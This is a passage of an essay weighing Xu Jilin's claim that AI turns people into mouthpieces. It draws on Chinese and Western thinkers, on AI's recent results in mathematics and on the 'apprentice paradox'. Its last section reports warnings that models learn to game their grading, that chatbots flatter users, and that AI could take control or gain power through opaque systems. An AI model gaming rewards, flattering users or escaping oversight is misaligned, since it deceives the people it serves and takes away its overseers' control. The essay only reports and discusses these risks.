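The claim that people are becoming like machines assumes that they used to be something better. Xu Ben (徐贲), an emeritus professor of English at Saint Mary's College of California, attacks a similar assumption in *AI无法取代人，是一种“修辞性的安慰”吗？* (2026) ("Is it 'rhetorical comfort' to say that AI cannot replace people?"). He was criticizing a speech in which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AI doesn't change human purposes and only amplifies human abilities. Xu Ben asks whose purposes Huang means, Newton's or those of an addict looking for the next dose at three in the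 morning. He argues that when Aristotle and Kant wrote about human purposes, they meant those of people who had fully developed their highest abilities. Aristotle knew that most people did not live that way, but talk like Huang's treats this ideal as a fact about everyone.

The newspaper 文汇报 (2017) (*Wenhui Daily*) reported a public discussion in Shanghai at which an engineer asked Yu Hai, a humanities scholar, about Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu Hai said that ordinary people's habits are mostly procedural, so algorithms can easily deal with them. He thought that only a very few people have minds that obey no algorithm.

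If Yu Hai is right, AI can't be turning most people into machines, because they already lived much like them. This objection does more damage to the claim credited to Xu Jilin than to his essay, where he doesn't claim that everyone has self-direction and divides users into those with a mind of their own and those without. He could also reply that it matters where a routine comes from. A farmer who does the same jobs every morning also lives by routine, but he or his village worked it out, and the next village may do things differently. People who take their routines from Doubao have less say in them, because the routines come from one company, which can change them overnight.

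Xu Ben also gives this reply some support. He writes that loneliness is often not a sign of depth and may be the numbness of people worn down by years of algorithmic entertainment. It can even mean that their *zhutixing* has collapsed, which implies that they once had it to some degree.

Xu Ben's explanation of why people's purposes differ so much is more awkward for Xu Jilin. He draws on life history theory, which biologists developed to explain how species divide their energy between survival and reproduction, and which psychologists have extended to individuals. On this account, children who grow up with scarcity and threat learn to take rewards immediately, while children with stable homes learn to plan over years. The extension to individuals is disputed, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Advice to be an architect is most useful to people whose upbringing has already taught them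 to plan.

The philosopher Zhou Guoping offers a less elitist ideal in *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026) ("In the age of AI, mental abilities are more precious"), published in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. He shares Xu Jilin's fear, and writes that AI will rule people who can't teach themselves. But he thinks that while only a few people make major contributions, everyone can develop a talent in a field they enjoy. If Xu adopted this view, self-direction would require an interest of one's own, which is easier to acquire than a scholar's framework.

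### A line drawn in the 1630s

In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Tobias Rees questions the distinction between humans and machines that Xu's claim relies on. Rees is a philosopher who founded an AI studio and is a visiting fellow at Google. He dates the clear-cut distinction to the 1630s, when it separated living beings with intelligence and an inner life from closed, predetermined mechanisms. He says that between the 17th and 19th centuries people used it to build almost their whole vocabulary for what is uniquely human, including agency, creativity, freedom and subjectivity (*zhutixing*).

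Rees thinks AI has broken down the distinction between human and machine. Earlier AI followed rules that engineers had written and failed when no rule applied. Today's systems learn for themselves and can handle new situations, so he credits them with a kind of agency, though not with life or an inner self. His earlier *Non-Human Words* (2022) examined how GPT-3 affects the modern concepts of human and machine. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University argues similarly in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI") that AI broke with the past when it changed from a tool into an agent.

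One objection is that "machine-like" works as a criticism mainly because it evokes older machines. Rees recalls Marx's complaint that factories turned workers into mindless extensions of the machinery. A person who resembled a steam-driven loom would be rigid and repetitive, but it is less clear what is wrong with resembling a system that can learn, improvise and discuss the *Odyssey*.

Xu could answer by giving up the word. A mouthpiece passes on answers to questions he never asked, and this is a loss whether the answers come from a machine, a priest or a newspaper. People have also kept their respect for independent judgment through earlier blows to their self-image. In *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017) ("AI: sprinting towards originality while ethics brakes"), a record of the same Shanghai discussion, Yu Hai lists three. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Marx put material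 needs before consciousness, and Freud found desire beneath respectable behaviour.

The ideal is also much older than the 1630s. Tong Shijun, a philosopher at Xu's university, quotes Mencius in *人工智能时代，是人类尊严的挑战时刻，也是彰显时刻* (2026) ("The age of AI challenges human dignity and also reveals it"). Mencius taught more than two thousand years ago that the eyes and ears do not think, so things lead them astray, but the heart can think and gains by thinking. The person led astray by things closely resembles Xu's careless user, and Mencius described him without any theory of machines.

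Rees keeps the part of the distinction that Xu needs. He says that however clever AI is, it "cannot be smart for me", because people have to find their way through life by their own thinking. He looks forward to a symbiosis with AI, but not one in which people hand over their thinking until they can barely do it. He even imagines AI doing the opposite of what Xu fears. A system that could read all of someone's messages, notes and photos might show them the patterns in their thinking and help them break free of those patterns. Rees insists that the system should run only on the person's own device. Otherwise, whoever ran it would know how to flatter the user.

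### What mathematics does to the specialist's confidence

Mathematics is a good test of Xu's claims that AI can't beat specialists in their own fields and can't take the last step in innovation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

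These were the specialists' own questions, and many good mathematicians had failed to answer them. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that prove a general statement false) made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so djbinder did not find that AI was mainly good at counterexamples.

Xu's claim about specialists is therefore wrong as a general rule. His reason for it is also doubtful, since systems that learned from existing mathematics have gone beyond what they learned. Zhou's version is weak in a similar way. He writes that AI accepts whatever most people believe and would have found Galileo guilty, but a counterexample can overturn a statement that most experts expected to be true. Zhou also thinks that machine learning can't produce a revolution on Einstein's scale. The count doesn't settle that, because answering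 a famous question is different from founding a new theory.

AI may take over history more slowly than mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, often by computer, but historians have no such test for a thesis about Chinese intellectuals in the 1920s. Some evidence also has to be gathered in person, as Xu Ben points out in *AI发展到今天，人文研究的“手搓”会慢慢消失吗？* (2026) ("Will handmade research in the humanities slowly disappear?"), an interview with the *Beijing News*. He recalls how the anthropologist Clifford Geertz won the trust of Balinese villagers by running away with them when police raided a cockfight. AI could have added up the bets but couldn't have won the villagers' trust in this way. Xu Jilin has less protection than Geertz, because his advantage is largely in documents, and he gives some of those to AI himself.

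Mathematicians have given a better reply. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Xu could say the same about history. Someone who accepts a correct thesis from Doubao without seeing why it is correct hasn't understood much.

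Zhou goes further, writing that whether a task is worth doing has nothing to do with whether AI can do it better. Good Go players are still obsessed with the game, even though the program AlphaGo can beat them. Xu's argument would be stronger if it relied on this position rather than on his confidence that specialists will beat AI. A person can choose a question and work through it without being the best at answering it. If AI became almost always right, Xu's warning about mouthpieces would matter more, since people would have even less reason to work anything out for themselves.

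### The professor as cyborg

Xu may also be an example of what he warns against, since he counts himself among the people AI is turning into cyborgs. He calls AI a lever for human abilities and compares writing with it to a love affair.

Xu's question about the little finger is weaker evidence of dependence than it sounds. The alternative to losing the finger is a whole life without phones or AI, and many in the audience may be thinking of their phones, which they need for payments, travel and work. The choice is also hypothetical, so nobody has to lose a finger. It would be fairer to ask people to choose between losing the finger and giving up chatbots but keeping their phones.

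Dependence is not always bad for thinking. People depend on writing, and Rees credits it with the rise of systematic self-reflection and abstract thought. But AI, unlike a pen, can suggest the next sentence. *AI都替我写完了，我还要不要思考？* (2026) ("If AI has written it all for me, do I still need to think?"), an article in the *Beijing News*, argues that AI helps writers most by turning a vague thought into fluent language, and regrets that most discussion treats this help as ghostwriting. This defense is fair for writers who know what they mean. However, a vague thought could become several different sentences, and a writer who accepts the first fluent one has let AI determine what the thought was.

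At the Shanghai event in 2017, Jiang Xiaoyuan took a much darker view of the cyborg. In 文汇报, he warned that merging with machines might be only a gentle way of eliminating humanity, because whoever could implant memories could control thought. Xu's cyborgs have no implants, but Ye Jinzhou (2023) argues in *危險的不只是侵入性腦機介面* ("Invasive brain-computer interfaces are not the only danger") that AI outside the body can do just as much harm to agency and freedom.

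Xu's reply is that the person must keep the final decision. Tong gives this reply a firmer basis, although he was not writing about Xu. In a talk that Lü Qian (2026) reported in *学者论道AI浪潮* ("Scholars discuss the AI wave"), he said that a decision about one's path in life is completely different in nature if a machine makes it. He would let AI be an assistant, or at most an agent, but never a master. He also asks people to keep thinking even when they could get the result without doing so. If they do, they can depend on AI for a great deal and still direct their own lives.

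Xu Ben, who writes with AI and defends the practice in public, says that AI is a great help to experts but takes over the work that used to turn beginners into experts. He calls this the "apprentice paradox" (学徒悖论). Beginners, who most need AI's help, may therefore be the least able to judge it. Xu Ben's interviewer had asked whether scholars can safely hand their chores to AI, when older historians learned their material by copying it onto cards. He largely agreed with the worry. He said that copying and sorting made historians sensitive to details that might turn out to matter years later, and he described the cabinet in which Leibniz hung handwritten excerpts so that he could rearrange them and notice connections.

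Xu Jilin's own position looks fairly stable. If Doubao shut down tomorrow, he would work more slowly and miss its company, but he could still write a lecture. Students who had never done the chores themselves would have no earlier skill to fall back on. Xu may therefore be able to combine dependence with self-direction for the rest of his career but be unable to pass that on. A university could make students do the work without AI first, as schools teach arithmetic before calculators, but Xu's rules for using AI don't require this.

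### The danger of losing control

Calling people's machine-like habits the "real" danger ranks them above the danger that AI escapes human control. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, gives a strong reason against that ranking. As Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

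The case for putting loss of control to AI first is that people might never recover from it. A country of mouthpieces could still reform its schools later. People who had lost control to AI might not be able to reform anything, and they would have lost their self-direction too. Even if the risk were much lower than Christiano thinks, a permanent disaster could easily outweigh a slow and partial harm.

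Shannon Vallor (2024) gives Xu some support in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, where she argues that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. Her argument is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't make an AI takeover less likely. Xu could also reply that he writes for teachers and general readers, who can't retrain a model but can decide how to prepare a lecture. This would justify his choice of subject, but not a claim that it is the greatest danger.

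The two dangers may be closely connected. In an interview with the editor of *The Economist*, which appeared in Chinese as *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026) ("Harari: humans need not beat AI, but knowing where to go takes wisdom"), Harari says AI could surpass people without ruling them. The danger, he says, is that people will hand it key decisions for the sake of efficiency, competition and convenience. In finance, for example, AI could gain power by running systems too complex for anyone to understand. People who already accept standard answers would hand over such decisions more easily. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), an article in *Twenty-First Century*, lists both weakened human autonomy and domination by AI as examples of losing control.

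Controlling AI also requires capable people. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the same forum as Tong that the stronger AI becomes, the better people must be at steering it. He called this the biggest challenge in AI at present. It is hard partly because users who can't tell flattery from help may give good ratings to a chatbot that only tells them what they want to hear. This is a mild form of the problem that worries Christiano.

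Still, either danger could occur without the other. AI could take control from people who think for themselves if they failed to understand the systems they had built, so better schools would not be enough to solve Christiano's problem. Engineers could solve that problem without solving Xu's, because a perfectly obedient AI could serve a population that had stopped asking its own questions.
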